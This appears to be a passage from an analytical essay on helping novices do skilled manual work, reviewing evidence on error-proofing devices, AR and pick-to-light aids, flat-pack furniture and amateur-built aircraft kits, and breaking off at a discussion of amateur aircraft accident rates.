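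Advice might help most with diagnosis. For *Talking about Machines* (1996), the anthropologist Julian Orr followed technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers. Xerox gave them manuals that were supposed to lead them step by step to the right repair, and these worked for faults the writers had foreseen. For other faults, the technicians swapped stories about similar machines until they had an explanation that fitted. An AI with records of every earlier repair could draw on more cases than any technician and tell a novice which part to replace. This advantage would be smaller on a new production line, which has no repair history, than on one of thousands of identical photocopiers.

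Toolmaking looks harder for a novice to do with an AI's advice. O*NET OnLine's *Tool and Die Makers*, from a US database of occupations, lists checking the dimensions of finished parts first among the job's tasks, and an AI could help a novice read a micrometer. But toolmakers also file, grind and polish parts until they fit, sometimes to within a ten-thousandth of an inch, and advice can't do that for a novice. Mistakes are also more expensive, because a ruined die may stop the line for weeks, whereas a ruined bracket wastes a few cents' worth of steel.

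However, an AI could teach toolmaking to machinists instead of complete novices. The United States has about five machinists for every toolmaker, by the bureau's larger count of toolmakers, and some machinists already become toolmakers. They can run the machines and have some feel for metal, so advice may be able to supply more of what they lack. It is not known whether an AI adviser could cut their remaining years of training to months. A company could test this by having some of its machinists build a die with the AI's help, then comparing the number of trials they need and the finished parts with those of an experienced toolmaker.

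## Measured effects of error-proofing devices

Redesigning work doesn't always require a toolmaker. One of the first devices described by Shigeo Shingo, the engineer associated with poka-yoke, was a small dish. Workers were assembling a switch with a spring under each of its two push buttons, and they sometimes forgot a spring. Grout and Downs explain in *A Brief Tutorial* that the solution was to have the worker first count two springs from the bin into the dish. If a spring was left in the dish when the switch was finished, a button was missing one, and the worker could correct the mistake immediately.

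Baudin (2014) objects in *Using Poka-Yoke Techniques for Early Defect Detection* that the dish adds a handling step to every switch. The dish will also be empty at the end if the worker put only one spring in it to begin with.

These workers already knew how to fit a spring. Lean Blog's *Poka-Yoke and Shigeo Shingo* (2024) quotes Shingo's argument that everyone occasionally forgets things, so a device that signals the omission works better than telling people to be careful. He first called the method baka-yoke, or fool-proofing, a name much like Jones's term from 1920. Manivannan's *Improve Productivity With Poka-Yoke* (2007) reports that the name changed after a worker at a Toyota body plant found it insulting and refused to use the devices.

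Error-proofing can also replace skill. Yo-yo players have to snap a spinning yo-yo back up before it loses too much speed. Grout (2007), in *Mistake-Proofing the Design of Health Care Processes*, describes a yo-yo with a clutch that does this for them. While the yo-yo spins fast, weights swing outwards and hold the clutch off the axle. When the yo-yo slows, springs close the clutch and it climbs back up, so a beginner doesn't need to learn the timing.

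### Stopping a mistake or signalling it

Shingo's devices fall into three types, according to what they check.

- A contact device checks the shape, position or presence of a part, often by touching it.
- A fixed-value device checks a number, as the dish does with springs.
- A motion-step device checks that the worker has done the steps in the right order. The website Commons OS gives the example of a machine that will not start until its safety guard is in place.

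Grout and Downs describe a contact device on a General Motors machine that welded nuts to sheet metal panels. The machine fed the nuts in underneath, where the operator couldn't see them. If the feed jammed, the machine cycled anyway, and sometimes nobody noticed the missing nut until someone tried to bolt a part to the finished body. GM ran an insulated wire through the electrode so that it touched only the nut. The machine now completes its cycle only if a nut is there to carry the current.

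GM's wire stops the work, but the dish only gives a signal, which a hurried worker can ignore. *Excerpts on Mistake-Proofing from “Lean Hospitals”* compares two blood-testing machines in a hospital laboratory. Staff could not load a rack backwards into the older machine. The newer one had only a warning sign, and the supervisor said people loaded racks backwards quite often, which jammed the machine and delayed results.

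### Trials in sheltered workshops

Some of the most direct evidence that error-proofing can open a job to new people comes from workers with disabilities. Treurnicht, Blanckenberg and van Niekerk (2011), in *Using Poka-Yoke Methods to Improve Employment Potential of Intellectually Disabled Workers*, adapted the assembly of ribbon cables, flat cables that connect parts of electronic equipment. A South African company needed them in sets of 30, in four lengths, for grape-packing equipment. The worker cuts a cable, lays it in a connector and presses a cover down, which forces small blades through the insulation to touch the wires.

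Treurnicht and colleagues began by listing six kinds of error:

- fitting the connector backwards or upside down
- fitting it at a slight angle, which can cause a short circuit
- cutting the cable to the wrong length
- misaligning the cable, so that the first wire doesn't meet the first pin
- using the press wrongly or leaving out the locking plate, so that the blades don't reach the wires
- cutting badly with the scissors, so that frayed strands touch each other

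They then built a workstation from standard industrial tools, with added devices to prevent or reveal these errors. For example, an interchangeable base set the length of the cable, and an electrical tester found short circuits.

Three people from a residential home in Stellenbosch, chosen with the help of an occupational therapist, assembled 120 cables over three days. Treurnicht and colleagues compared their times with those of a skilled worker who had practised the job more than 100 times. Two reached a comparable level of productivity. The third understood the job but could not do it productively, because he used a wheelchair and had trouble handling small components. The devices had apparently removed most of the need to remember and judge, but he still had to pick up the parts.

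The comparison covered only assembly times, so it doesn't show whether the cables were as good as the skilled worker's. The three also had an evaluator who gave them feedback and kept the workplace organised. There was no trial at an ordinary bench, so it's unclear how much the devices contributed.

After a redesign of the fixture used to assemble fuel clamps, the average error rate among workers with cognitive disabilities fell from 52 percent to about 1 percent, and their productivity rose by 80 percent. Before the change, only the more able workers could do the job. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but probably not such a large fall in errors.

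In *Universal design of workplaces through the use of Poka-yokes*, Miralles, Holt and colleagues (2011) counted how many jobs error-proofing devices made accessible. They studied a Spanish workshop that assembles and packs products for large companies and has to compete for its contracts. In one section of twenty people, twelve had difficulty at one or more of five workstations. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how many of the twelve could not do each job acceptably.

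| Job | Main change | Unable before | Unable after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing screws | Board with one cell for each part | 5 | 0 |
| Bending corner protectors | Form that gives the right shape | 6 | 0 |
| Cutting strips of stickers | Template with marks for each length | 7 | 5 |
| Driving screws | Fixed screwdriver, with a guide for the part | 7 | 3 |
| Assembling lamps | Colour coding, wire guide and kits | 12 | 8 |

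At first, 37 of the 60 combinations of worker and job were impossible. Miralles and colleagues give the final number as 15, but the details they report add up to 16. They also say the devices cost very little and made the work easier for people who could already do it. But the lamp kits required another worker to arrange the parts beforehand.

An AI watching through a camera could have replaced some of these devices. It could have counted the screws and told workers where to cut the stickers, and the changes to those two tasks accounted for 7 of the 21 new combinations. The bending form and the fixed screwdriver accounted for another 10, but workers needed physical help with those tasks. At the lamp station, which accounted for the remaining 4, they needed both guidance and physical help.

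These proportions would differ for other novices. An accountant who has never packed screws can already count to 25, so the board would mainly protect against lapses of attention. The form might help the accountant about as much as it helped the workers in Spain.

To measure how much skill a device replaces, researchers would need to test novices and experienced workers, each with and without the device. Shinde, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Implementation of a Smart Single-Station Manual Assembly Cell*, tested only novices, at an ordinary bench and at an electronic workstation. The five novices made 10 defective products out of 100 at the bench and 3 out of 100 at the workstation. With numbers this small, some of the difference could be chance.

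### Ratings and company figures

Stadnicka and Antonelli (2024), in *Classification graph of Poka-Yoke techniques for industrial applications*, examined 139 devices in 24 companies, of which 11 supplied the car industry, 9 supplied the aviation industry and 4 were in metal processing. They found the companies at lean manufacturing meetings where firms had presented their devices, so the sample probably leaves out most devices that failed.

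Stadnicka and Antonelli rate a solution's effectiveness by whether it is a technical device or a procedure, whether it prevents the mistake or reports it, whether it uses a physical barrier or a signal, and whether the worker can carry on regardless. A barrier that makes the mistake impossible gets the highest rating, and written procedures rank near the bottom.

These ratings are assumed rather than measured. Stadnicka and Antonelli point out that without a control group, it is not always possible to say how many defects a device has prevented. Their scheme assumes that redesign works better than instruction, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim.

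One of Stadnicka and Antonelli's three worked examples is close to an AI adviser. A camera identifies each part as the worker puts it down, and the system alerts the worker if the part is wrong or out of order. They give figures for how well the software recognised parts, but not for how many mistakes workers made with and without it. They don't rate the system highly, because the worker can still pick up the wrong part. That seems harsh for a job where putting the part back takes a few seconds, but it would be fair for drilling, where a warning after the hole is made comes too late.

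Companies report much more impressive results. The edition of Grout's book published by AHRQ, the US government's health research agency, includes several. Among manufacturers, TRW cut defects from 288 per million parts to 2, and DE-STA-CO cut omitted parts from 800 per million to 10. Lucent's power systems division installed 3,300 devices in three years and estimated that each saved about $2,545 after costs, or $8.4 million in total.

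Most published evidence on error-proofing comes from company reports like these, which have no comparison group. A company that adopts error-proofing has often just decided to take quality seriously, and may be retraining staff, changing suppliers and replacing old machines at the same time. It is also more likely to start with its worst process, which might have improved anyway.

The cost figures are easier to believe, since a company knows what it paid for a device. Shingo gave the costs of 112 devices. The median was about $100 in 1986 dollars, and about 90% cost $1,000 or less. At Dana Corporation, a production worker made a device in his garage for $6, and it eliminated a defect that had been costing $500,000 a year. Savings that large relative to cost were probably rare, but a $100 device that saves only ten cents a unit still breaks even at 1,000 units.

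Thinking of the device is often the hard part. Grout counts 702 published examples in four collections for manufacturers, and an AI could search all of them for one that suits a new job. Its suggestions would not all have to work. Hirano, a Japanese author whom Grout cites, advises factories to try any device at once if it has a better than even chance of working, because they can throw away the spoiled parts.

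### Connectors that fit only the right port

Hospitals can't experiment so freely, and a new device may need clinical trials or official approval. But many hospital tasks consist of matching one thing to another, and a physical shape can help most with those.

Feeding tubes and IV lines used to have the same type of fitting, so a nurse could accidentally send liquid food into a patient's bloodstream, sometimes with fatal results. Newer feeding tubes have a differently shaped connector that should not fit an IV line. The nurse doesn't have to remember anything for this to work, just as nobody needed training to insert a floppy disk, which went into the drive only one way.

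The mechanical argument for these connectors is strong, but the size of their effect is harder to establish. Deadly misconnections are rare, so one hospital could go years without any and learn little about whether the new connectors helped. Grout takes his defect rates from manufacturing, where he says data are available. Researchers could better compare student nurses with experienced ones in a simulated ward, where they could create hundreds of chances to make the mistake without risking a patient.

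A connector also prevents only one kind of error, so staff can still connect the wrong patient's tube, use the wrong bag of food, or make the connection badly. *Excerpts on Mistake-Proofing* describes a hospital that bought tubing with small wings on its connectors, which gave nurses so much leverage that they overtightened the connectors. The hospital put up signs against overtightening, although different tubing might have solved the problem.

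### What the devices miss

A designer can block only the mistakes that somebody has thought of. Grout adds that the designer usually needs to understand what causes them, and that complicated systems fail in combinations nobody expected. New workers may be especially good at finding these failures, since they don't know what everyone else takes for granted. An AI adviser might help by noticing that something looks wrong even when no device checks for it.

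Devices that detect missing parts can also miss poor technique when every part is in place. The GM wire detects a missing nut but not a weak weld, and Shingo's dish is empty whether the springs are straight or crooked. Grout and Downs conclude that error-proofing is less effective than statistical control against defects that come from variation in measurements. In statistical control, inspectors measure samples and watch for drift, such as holes getting slightly smaller as a drill wears. Sampling does let some defects through, as Shingo objected, but a device that only checks whether there is a hole would let through every hole that is too small.

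Workers can bypass many devices. On a Ford engine line that Manivannan describes, assemblers had to choose between two similar sensors. An alarm sounded if they reached into the wrong bin, and the power tool shut off if the way the sensor tightened showed that it was the wrong one. The tool worked again once the assembler acknowledged the error. This is sensible if the assembler stops to think, but after many false alarms an assembler may acknowledge the next one without looking. Grout also warns that people who rely on a device may take less care, which makes its failure more dangerous.

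Devices also wear out, and the failure may be invisible. If the insulation on GM's wire wore through, the wire could touch the electrode, and current would flow without a nut. The machine would then run without attaching a nut to the panel, as it did before the device was added, but the operator would believe this could no longer happen. Someone would have to test the machine without a nut from time to time to check that it stayed idle.

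## Experiments with lights, augmented reality and sequence-enforcing tools

Shingo's dish and GM's wire each deal with one mistake in one job. Factories and warehouses also use electronic aids that they can reprogram for each new job. Most give the worker instructions, and some do not move on until the worker has followed them. Experiments with these aids are also evidence about AI advisers, since an AI with a camera and a headset could supply much the same information.

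### How the aids work

In a pick-to-light system, a lamp at each bin on a shelf shows the worker where to reach. *The Effect of Pick-by-Light-Systems on Situation Awareness in Order Picking Activities* (Stockinger, Steinebach and colleagues, 2020) tested a version in which each bin had a row of lights, and the number lit showed how many parts to take. The worker then pressed a button to light the next bin.

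Augmented reality (AR) adds computer images to a person's view of the real world. A projector above a bench can shine a green patch on the right box and outline where the part goes, or a headset can show the same things. Some systems also use a camera and software that recognises hands or parts, so they can show the next instruction automatically and warn the worker of a mistake.

An electric screwdriver with a controller can enforce the order of work as well as show it. The controller stores the order of the screws and the torque, or turning force, that each one needs. The motor won't start until the worker has, for example, scanned the right part or picked up the right bit, and it stops at the set torque. Some controllers also measure how far the screw has turned, because a screw that goes tight too early has probably gone in crooked. The worker doesn't have to judge how hard to tighten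 a screw, whereas the drill jig's operator still had to judge how hard to tighten a clamp.

Kirsh's perfect adviser could do the work of the lamp, the projector and even the camera, but could not shut off the screwdriver's motor. Experiments on novices are much easier to find for lamps and headsets than for screwdrivers, so the best test of enforcing a sequence of steps comes from a warehouse scanner.

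### Repairing a windshield twice

Gürerk, Bohné and Alvarez Alonso (2025), in *Productivity and learning effects of augmented reality head-mounted displays*, compared headsets with smartphones for showing instructions during a real repair. At a training centre in Zaragoza, Spain, an expert damaged windshields with a metal ball on a rubber band to imitate a stone chip. Apprentices aged 15 to 23, who were studying car work but had not learned this job, repaired them. Eleven read the instructions on a headset and twelve on a smartphone. Four weeks later, each apprentice repaired another windshield with the same device.

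| | Headset | Smartphone |
|---|---|---|
| First repair: minutes | 49.4 | 47.9 |
| First repair: quality (out of 25) | 19.2 | 15.9 |
| Second repair: minutes | 34.9 | 40.1 |
| Second repair: quality (out of 25) | 16.6 | 19.3 |

At first the headset group did better work than the smartphone group in about the same time. By the second repair they were faster, but their work was no longer better. Its average quality was lower than the smartphone group's, though that difference could be chance. There is weak evidence that the headset users who took longer on the second repair did better work, so some of them may have hurried, and saving five minutes is not worth much if the windshield has to be repaired again.

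The two apps were almost identical, with a few lines of text on each screen, so the experiment compares reading the same instructions on a headset and on a phone. Gürerk and colleagues suggest that by the second repair the apprentices needed only reminders, such as how long to polish the resin, and could get them faster from the headset than from a phone. No skilled repairer did the job for comparison, and nobody tried it without instructions.

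### Headsets and tablets against paper

*Understanding the potential of Augmented Reality in manufacturing processes* (Kaufmann, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft, pooled earlier experiments that compared AR with ordinary instructions. It found a small reduction in time, a medium reduction in errors and a small to medium reduction in mental load. By the usual convention, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation and a medium one about half. The results varied between studies more than chance would explain, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job.

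In some experiments, paper works as well as augmented reality (AR) or better. Abdullah, Vibhav and Rahman (2024), in *Comparing the Efficacy of Virtual Reality Training, Augmented Reality Instruction*, asked 24 students to add the last 28 pieces to a Lego truck, in ten steps. Those with printed instructions averaged 5.9 minutes and 0.6 errors, and those with an AR headset averaged 8.2 minutes and 1.3 errors. A third group, which practised in virtual reality first, averaged 7.2 minutes and 2 errors. The study's own statistical test does not support the abstract's claim that paper was significantly faster. The AR group had to press virtual buttons in mid-air to see each animation, which is a lot of effort for a ten-step job with clear printed pictures. None of the students was willing to wear either headset for more than three hours at a stretch.

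The most favourable result comes from *Experimental Assessment of Digital Work Instructions Supporting Assembly Procedures* (2026). People who had never seen the mechanism assembled part of a servo drive, a type of motor system, in ten steps. Five assemblies used paper documents and the other five used instructions on a tablet.

| | Paper | Tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 1,084.8 s | 599.4 s |
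| Fastest and slowest | 762 s and 1,430 s | 543 s and 688 s |
| Errors in five assemblies | 56 | 9 |
| Steps that needed help | 29 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

These very large differences reflect the content of the instructions more than the choice between paper and a screen. The paper group had to work out the steps from a technical drawing, whereas the tablet gave the steps in order, with photographs, videos and checks. Printed instructions could have included most of this. The experiment shows how badly engineering drawings work as instructions for novices. The Lego students, who had good printed instructions, had no such trouble.

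Tracking the user's progress may help further. In *Integrative Object and Pose to Task Detection* (2020), an AR aid that used neural networks to recognise the current step cut average assembly time by 69 seconds, or 20 percent, compared with written steps alone.

### Lamps and scanners in a warehouse

In *Comparative Study of Selected Order-Picking Methods* (2025), students pushed a cart around a laboratory warehouse and collected balls from bins. Each student filled five orders of five balls with each method they tried. The first method used a paper list of locations such as D-3-5, meaning zone D, third shelf, fifth bin. The second had a lamp and a button at every bin. In the third, a single swivelling lamp pointed a beam at the right bin, and the student had to scan that bin's barcode before the beam moved on.

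| Method | Students | Picks | Wrong picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper list | 28 | 700 | 48 (6.9%) |
| Lamp and button at each bin | 71 | 1,775 | 41 (2.3%) |
| Swivelling lamp and scanner | 71 | 1,775 | 21 (1.2%) |

The lamps at the bins were the fastest method, and the scanner had the fewest errors, even though 29 people complained that it was hard to use. Paper may look worse than it should, because the students who tried it did so on their first day, then collected the same balls in the same order with the other two methods on the second.

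Most of the errors with the bin lamps happened because students took the ball from the bin above the lamp instead of the one below it. The study recommends warning newcomers about common mistakes, but moving the lamps or adding an arrow to each would probably work better.

Because the scanner wouldn't let students continue after a wrong scan, they could correct many of those 21 errors on the spot. However, the scanner read the label on the shelf, not the ball, so a student could scan the right label and still take a ball from the next bin. Similarly, a screwdriver can count six good screws even if the worker has fitted the wrong part underneath.

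*Comparative Study of Selected Order-Picking Methods* describes an earlier experiment that helps to separate the effect of guidance from the effect of checking. Twelve people did ten tasks with each method. They made 161 errors with a paper list, 59 with a paper list and a scanner, and 30 with lamps and buttons. Adding the scanner check to the paper list therefore removed more than 60 percent of the errors, although it made paper the slowest method. In a trial with eight students, however, lamps led to more errors than paper.

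Stockinger and colleagues tested whether people who follow lights stop noticing what is around them. They interrupted 31 people during picking and asked 13 questions, such as which part they had just picked and whether a signal light was on in the background. People answered about as well with lights as with a list. They found the list more demanding, but their hearts beat faster with the lights, perhaps because they were working faster.

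### Do novices catch up with experts?

Few of these experiments include an expert, so they mostly show that novices do better with one aid than with another. The servo-drive study has a benchmark, a standard time of 720 seconds. All five tablet users beat it, and every paper user was slower. (According to the text, one paper user met the standard, but the fastest time reported for paper is 762 seconds.) A standard time is the time a factory allows for a job, and an expert may be much faster. The tablet users also still made 1.8 errors per assembly.

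The warehouse experiment included one person with nine years' experience of picking. She made no errors with any method and was among the fastest with the paper list. The students averaged 0.6 errors in 25 picks with the bin lamps and 0.3 with the scanner, much closer to her accuracy than they were with paper. This comparison is limited because it relies on a single expert.

The gap between novices and experts can also narrow partly because the aid slows experts down. *Evaluating Digital Work Instructions with Augmented Reality versus Paper-based Documents* (Eversberg and Lambrecht, 2023) mentions an 11-day trial on a carmaker's assembly line in which projected instructions helped untrained workers while they were learning. In a long-term field study, probably the same trial, Markus Funk found that such instructions slowed down experts, and also novices once they had learned the job. *Augmented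 Reality Training for Industrial Assembly Work* (Büttner, Prilla and Röcker, 2020) took this as a reason to test projectors for training only, to be switched off afterwards.

### Taking the aid away

Büttner and colleagues had people memorize how to assemble a 24-part pneumatic model from a construction kit. Each person learned from a human trainer, a projector or a paper manual until they could assemble the model without help. They came back the next day and again a week after the first session. The table gives averages for the 24 people in the analysis.

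| Taught by | Minutes on first day | Errors next day | Errors after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | 38 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Projector | 42 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Paper manual | 39 | 5.6 | 2.4 |

The next day, people who had learned from the trainer remembered the job much better than the others. The projector was not clearly better than the paper manual, although it did prevent people from confidently learning the job wrong, as two people with the manual had. The table leaves those two out. The differences after a week could easily be due to chance, and by then anyone who had made errors on the second day had practised again.

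The trainer watched, answered questions and gave less help as the learner improved. A capable AI adviser might do all of this. If so, the first row of the table is a better guide than the second to what it could achieve. The trainer could also demonstrate each step by hand, whereas an AI could only show it on a screen.

Welding tests a person's touch, unlike assembling a construction kit. For *WeldAR*, Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues (2026) built a headset into a welding helmet and attached a motion sensor to the torch. While a novice welded, the display showed whether the torch was too fast, too slow, at the wrong angle or too far from the metal. Twenty-four novices trained with this display and, separately, with instructional videos, and half used the display first. After 28 practice welds with each method, they immediately made six test welds without feedback.

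In the first test, people who had trained with the display kept the torch closer to the target speed and angle than those who had watched videos. This is some of the best evidence that real-time advice can help with manual skills, although the drill press example made that seem doubtful. Clawson and the other wartime welders might have learned faster with such a helmet.

Xu and colleagues also report that the group that began with videos got much worse when it lost the display. But that group used the videos before the display, so it had improved with practice rather than getting worse. The fair comparison is between the two groups' first tests, which involved only 12 people per group and took place minutes after training. The scores measure how the torch moved, not how strong the welds were, and no skilled welder took the test.

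The display did not help people keep the torch at the right distance from the metal. This may be partly because the sensor was off by 2.6 millimetres on average, and the acceptable range was only 9 millimetres wide.

People who repeat a job soon stop needing the aid. In *Augmenting Learning with Augmented Reality* (2023), most participants said they no longer needed AR after assembling a marine engine's fuel module two or three times. Novices normally take weeks or months to learn this assembly. Eversberg and Lambrecht cite an experiment with 30 inexperienced people in which AR saved time in the first 13 repetitions. An aid therefore helps most when people's work keeps changing. If an AI gave its workers a different one-off job every day, they would always be in the early period when guidance helps.

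### Toy bricks and real parts

Many AR experiments use Lego because it is cheap, safe and the same everywhere. But Lego is already an extreme case of redesigned work. The studs align each brick and hold it in place, so the builder needs no tools and very little touch. The remaining work is finding the right brick and the right position, which is a problem that information can solve. Success with Lego may carry over to products that snap together, but it is little evidence that AR would help with filing, welding or feeling for a connector behind a panel.

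Visual guidance can make people faster but less accurate. In *Enhancing User Performance and Human Factors through Visual Guidance*, Pietschmann, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) had 29 people build a Lego car in 63 steps. Everyone wore a headset that showed a virtual instruction page. Two of the three groups also saw arrows and holograms that marked each part and where it went. This guidance cut the time by 31 percent but significantly increased the number of mistakes. For one of these two groups, the holograms disappeared when the user's hands came within 10 centimetres, and only that group was significantly faster than the people with just the page. The other group complained that the holograms got in the way.

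Eversberg and Lambrecht point out that most evaluations use inexperienced people such as computer science students. That matters less here than it would for a factory with a trained workforce, because the question is about novices, though students may find instructions easier to follow than many other novices would. Funk, Mayer and Schmidt (2015) tested projected instructions with 15 cognitively impaired workers in a sheltered workshop. In the best cases, the workers were three times as fast with projections as with pictures and made 50 percent fewer errors.

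Of the more realistic tasks, the windshield repair gave mixed results, while the servo drive and the welding gave good ones. Boeing also reported a 25 percent cut in aircraft wiring time, according to *A Comparative Study of Handheld Augmented Reality Interaction Techniques* (Hönemann, Konopka and colleagues, 2025). So AR can help with real work, but the size of an effect in a Lego experiment does not reliably predict its size in a factory.

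### What somebody has to prepare

All of these aids need to be set up before they work. A pick-to-light system needs a lamp at every bin, a record of what each bin contains, and someone to refill the bins correctly. A torque tool needs the right setting for each screw. Pietschmann and colleagues needed a hologram of each Lego part, a printed sheet showing where the parts lay, and a patterned target so that the headset could line up its images with the table.

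The welding helmet came out of a 26-month collaboration with a training organisation. It also needed a calibration station clamped to the bench, and before each weld the learner touched a glowing dot with the torch to realign the display. In a preliminary test, tracking still drifted at some point in a quarter of the welds. Büttner and colleagues had an assistant watch people work and press a key to move the projector to the next step, because their hand-tracking camera was unreliable when someone picked up several parts at once.

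Somebody also has to write the instructions, a task developers call authoring. Gürerk and colleagues filmed the whole windshield repair, divided it into screens of three to five lines, and checked the instructions by having an expert repair a windshield with the headset. The author must also position each image in three dimensions if the AR places images on the work itself. Hönemann and colleagues examined 60 authoring tools and found two main groups. Tools in the first group can build almost anything but require a programmer. Those in the second require little or no programming but usually suit only one kind of use. They cite a review in which about 64 percent of industrial AR applications were custom-built, so even a small change could be expensive.

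Newer tools let an expert create instructions by doing the job. For the servo drive, someone recorded the assembly and a spoken commentary with a tablet, then arranged the recording into steps and added text, pictures and checks. *Industrial Augmented Reality* (Lorenz, Knopp et al.) describes a 14-month trial of a system that let maintenance workers write their own AR instructions without an AR specialist.

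Authoring, like tooling, takes the same time however many units are made, so it adds the most time per unit on short runs. Funk (2018) describes a refurbished car starter that takes about three minutes to assemble. If authoring took eight hours (an invented figure), it would add 48 minutes per starter on a run of ten, or 16 times the assembly time, but only about three seconds per starter on a run of 10,000.

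The servo-drive study estimates that a tablet system would pay for itself after about 260 assemblies, based on a first-year cost of €3,330 and a saving of €12.82 per assembly. This is too optimistic because it leaves out the cost of authoring, which the study lists only as "varied". It also assumes that every assembly on paper would go as badly as a novice's first attempt, with 11 errors at €1 each. If only the time saved is counted, which is worth about €2 per assembly, the system would pay for itself after roughly 1,650 assemblies.

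Published figures on whether AI shortened authoring in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The most useful test would be to time technicians writing instructions for the same job with and without AI, then count the errors novices make with each version. An AI that can program should at least remove the need for a programmer, and could turn an expert's commentary into written steps. People would still have to spend time on the filming, the calibration and the trial run.

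An AI that talks to the worker may not need most of this preparation. It could use a camera and say "the long grey part by your left hand", so nobody would have to build or line up a hologram. It would still need information about how the job is done, and its camera would have to show whether the part was in backwards. Somebody might have to assemble the first unit of a new machine without the AI's help.

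## Furniture, aircraft and weapons designed for untrained builders

Some manufacturers have applied the idea behind Lego's studs to furniture, aircraft and weapons so that people with no training in the trade could make them.

### Flat-pack furniture

A cabinetmaker who builds a bookcase saws the boards square, marks out the joints and trims them until they fit. Someone who buys a flat-pack bookcase gets boards that a factory has already cut and drilled. Wooden pegs called dowels go into matching holes in two boards and line them up. The buyer also screws a metal pin into one board and slides its head into the edge of the other, where a small round fitting called a cam catches it. Giving the cam about half a turn with a screwdriver pulls the joint tight.

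The buyer doesn't have to measure anything, but the factory has to drill the holes in the right places. If one is a few millimetres off, the pin may miss the cam, and most buyers have neither the tools nor the skill to correct it. The boards therefore have to be interchangeable, like the parts of Jefferson's musket locks. That takes accurate drilling machines and people who know how to set them, which the manufacturer can afford because it sells thousands of identical bookcases.

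Many of the instruction booklets contain only pictures, which saves the manufacturer from translating them. Buyers of simple products probably lose little by this. *Evaluating instructional formats and performance metrics in manual assembly task* reports an experiment with 40 people in which adding colour and text to the instructions made only a slight difference, which could have been chance. The paper still concludes that the right format can improve performance, but its result hardly supports this. Words might matter more for products that are harder to assemble.

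The design of the product can matter more than the instructions. *Effect of Product Structure on Manual Assembly Performance* reports an experiment in which 24 people each assembled one of two products, with or without instructions. A standard method that adds up the time for each hand movement predicted that both products would take equally long. But the product with a hierarchical structure, in which the builder makes several sub-assemblies and then joins them, took significantly longer than the one with a vertical structure. The experiment found no effect of instructions, though with only about six people in each group, it could have missed a moderate benefit. It is still useful evidence for redesign because few experiments vary the product and the instructions separately. Both products also took much longer than predicted, presumably because the method allows no time for working out what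 goes where.

Designers may be able to estimate this difficulty in advance. Times Higher Education reported in 2003 that Miles Richardson, a PhD student at Derby University, had identified seven characteristics that all self-assembly products share. He then timed people as they assembled furniture kits, counted their errors, and worked out how much each characteristic added to the difficulty, which gave him a formula for rating kits. An AI could use a formula like this to compare hundreds of designs before a factory made any of them, though someone would still have to watch a few novices assemble the best one.

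### Aircraft kits and the 51 percent rule

Assembly mistakes are more dangerous in an aircraft than in a bookcase because they can kill the builder. Even so, amateurs had built nearly 33,000 of the aircraft in the United States by 2012, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's study *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012). That was almost a tenth of the country's general aviation fleet, which is mostly small private planes.

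The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets people build aircraft for education or recreation without meeting the design rules for manufacturers, but they must do the major part of the work themselves. The FAA's *Certification and Operation of Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2009) defines this as more than half of the fabrication and assembly tasks. In its example, if the kit's manufacturer has done 40 percent of the tasks, the builder may pay other people to do less than 10 percent.

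The law limits how much of the work a kit designer can take away from the builder. According to EAA Experimenter (2013), a magazine of the Experimental Aircraft Association, people came to think that the Eagle kit was far too complete to qualify, and a working group drew up a checklist of tasks to decide such cases. The FAA checks whether a kit leaves enough work to the amateur, but not whether the kit is airworthy. An inspector examines the aircraft once, after the builder has finished it.

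The earliest amateur builders worked from plans and raw materials. Kits with factory-made parts appeared in the 1970s, and they have since become much easier to build. The table gives estimates for several Van's Aircraft models, based on the company's *Time to Build* and another of its guides.

| Model | Type of kit | Hours to build |
|---|---|---|
| RV-3, RV-4 | Older design | 2,000–2,200 |
| RV-7, RV-8, RV-9 | Pre-punched parts | 1,400–1,800 |
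| RV-14 | Matched holes | 1,000–1,300 |
| RV-12 | Modern light aircraft | About 800 |

With an older kit, the builder has to make a jig to hold the wing frame in line, then mark and drill long rows of rivet holes. In a matched-hole kit, the factory has already punched the holes in both the frame and the metal skin. The builder lines up the holes and puts temporary pins through them, which gives the wing the right shape without a jig. Kitplanes, a magazine for builders, reports that ready-made wiring for the RV-14 saves hundreds of hours. The RV-14 takes about half as long to build as the RV-4, although it is larger.

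A quick-build kit, in which the factory has already assembled much of the wings and body, saves another 35 to 50 percent of the build time, according to Van's Aircraft (2025). The saving comes from moving work from the customer to factory workers, not from making the work easier. The FAA (2016) found that both the standard and the quick-build RV-14 could satisfy the 51 percent rule, which counts tasks, not hours.

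Builders often take longer than manufacturers estimate. In Kitplanes' *Beyond the Stats*, Kerry Fores, who spent most of a 21-year career at the kit maker Sonex helping customers, advises doubling those estimates. In an EAA survey that the NTSB analysed, the median aircraft took 2,000 hours over four years. About 55 percent of kit builders finished in under 2,000 hours, compared with 41 percent of those who worked from plans. That difference probably understates how much time kits save, because people who work from plans more often choose a simple, single-seat aircraft.

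Better kits have also changed who builds aircraft. Dozens of groups of teenagers have built the RV-12 in programmes such as one run by an EAA chapter in Florida. But Fores noticed that as Sonex's kits became more complete, they attracted less skilled customers, who expected more and asked for more help. People who make their own parts can easily correct a mistake, but a kit builder may have to order an expensive replacement.

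The redesign also costs money. According to Fores, building an RV-3, which dates from the early 1970s, is still close to building from scratch because too few people want one to justify developing a modern kit. Flying's *Ultimate Issue* gives the high cost of developing kits as one reason so few new companies enter the business.

### How many builders finish

Nobody knows how many projects end in a finished aircraft. EAA's *The Top Five Project Killers* gives a "squishy" estimate that 20 to 30 percent of builders give up, based on conversations with manufacturers and advisers. MakerPlane, an open-source aircraft project, thought as many as three in four might give up, according to Military Aerospace's *Aircraft stats* (2013). Each had a reason to prefer its own number, since the EAA wants to encourage builders and MakerPlane wanted to offer them something easier.

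Even an exact completion rate would not measure how hard an aircraft kit is to build, because kits also go unfinished for other reasons. A company sold 3,000 kits for a tiny aircraft called the BD-5, and fewer than 150 flew. Fores blames this largely on the bankruptcy of the company that made the engine. Other builders run out of money or time, which is easy to do in a four-year project.

### Why amateur-built aircraft crash

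From 2001 to 2010, amateur-built aircraft had 2.5 to 3 times as many accidents per hour flown as similar factory-built aircraft, and about four times as many fatal accidents, according to the NTSB. The table shows the share of accidents in which each event was the main event.

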